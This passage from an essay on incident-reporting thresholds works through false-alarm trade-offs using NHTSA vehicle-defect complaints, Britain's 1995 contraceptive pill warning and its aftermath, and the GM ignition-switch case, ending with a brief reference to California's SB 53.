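Each successive cut in the threshold adds many more false alarms per month of delay saved. Suppose five real defects appear each year. Lowering the threshold from 46 to 42 adds about one false alarm for every six months of delay saved. Lowering it from 42 to 38 adds between four and five for every month saved, and lowering it from 38 to 34 adds about 70. At the lowest threshold, each of the 20 people investigating defects at NHTSA in 2015 would have had to deal with 30 false alarms a year, as well as the real defects.

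Better statistical methods shorten the delay for a similar number of false alarms. If the regulator added up three months of reports and set the threshold at 100, it would have about 13 false alarms a year and would detect a defect that began at the start of a quarter in about four months on average, compared with seven for the monthly test with a similar number of false alarms. Sequential tests also accumulate evidence.

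The right threshold also depends on what happens after the alarm. A mistaken internal investigation wastes some staff time, and a mistaken rollback of a chatbot leaves users without the newer version for a few days. A public warning about a medicine can do much more damage, even when the risk is real.

### Britain's 1995 pill warning

On 18 October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that contraceptive pills containing the hormones gestodene or desogestrel carried about twice the risk of venous blood clots as older pills. The absolute risks were small, at roughly 30 clots a year per 100,000 women on the newer pills and 15 on the older ones. The figure in pregnancy was about 60.

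About 1.5 million women were taking the newer pills. If the estimates were right, switching all of them to an older pill would have prevented about 225 clots a year and perhaps two to five deaths. But many women stopped taking the pill altogether. Abortions in England and Wales, which had fallen every year since 1990, rose 9%, from about 154,300 in 1995 to 167,900 in 1996. The timing and the sudden reversal make the warning the most likely main cause, though it may not explain all of the increase.

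The warning's benefit is harder to find. Farmer and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2000 that the newer pills' share of use had dropped from 53% to 14%, with no significant change in the rate of clots among pill users. If the newer pills doubled the risk, this shift should have cut the rate by about a quarter. Later reviews have mostly found that the newer pills carry a higher risk, so the committee was probably right about the direction of the effect. A warning that led with the absolute risks might have persuaded more women to switch pills and fewer to stop.

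### Can more reports bury the signal?

One objection to more reporting is that nobody will have time to read the reports carefully. NHTSA received about 42,000 complaints in 2012 and nearly 78,000 in 2014. One employee screened them all, about 330 per working day, while spending half his time on other duties. He judged each complaint within seconds and set aside about 90%.

Extra reports help only if they concern the fault. In the example above, a defect adds 10 reports to a normal 25, which is two standard deviations. With four times as many relevant reports, it would add 40 to a normal 100, which is four standard deviations and much easier to detect. But if vague codes lead the regulator to mix in 75 unrelated reports instead, the defect still adds only 10, now to a normal 100. That is one standard deviation, which is easy to mistake for chance.

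Volume also does not explain why NHTSA missed its best clue about GM's switch. In 2007 two NHTSA employees reviewed the state trooper's report on the Wisconsin crash, and neither recorded the trooper's finding about the key. One, an airbag investigator, noted that the crash recorder showed the key in "accessory", but attributed the airbags' failure to the delay between the first and last impacts. NHTSA officials said they were unsure at the time about when the airbags were supposed to work.

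The GM case is therefore a better argument for consistent codes and trained readers than for fewer reports. A very high reporting threshold can leave too few reports for staff to recognise a trend, and this may happen in California under SB 53.
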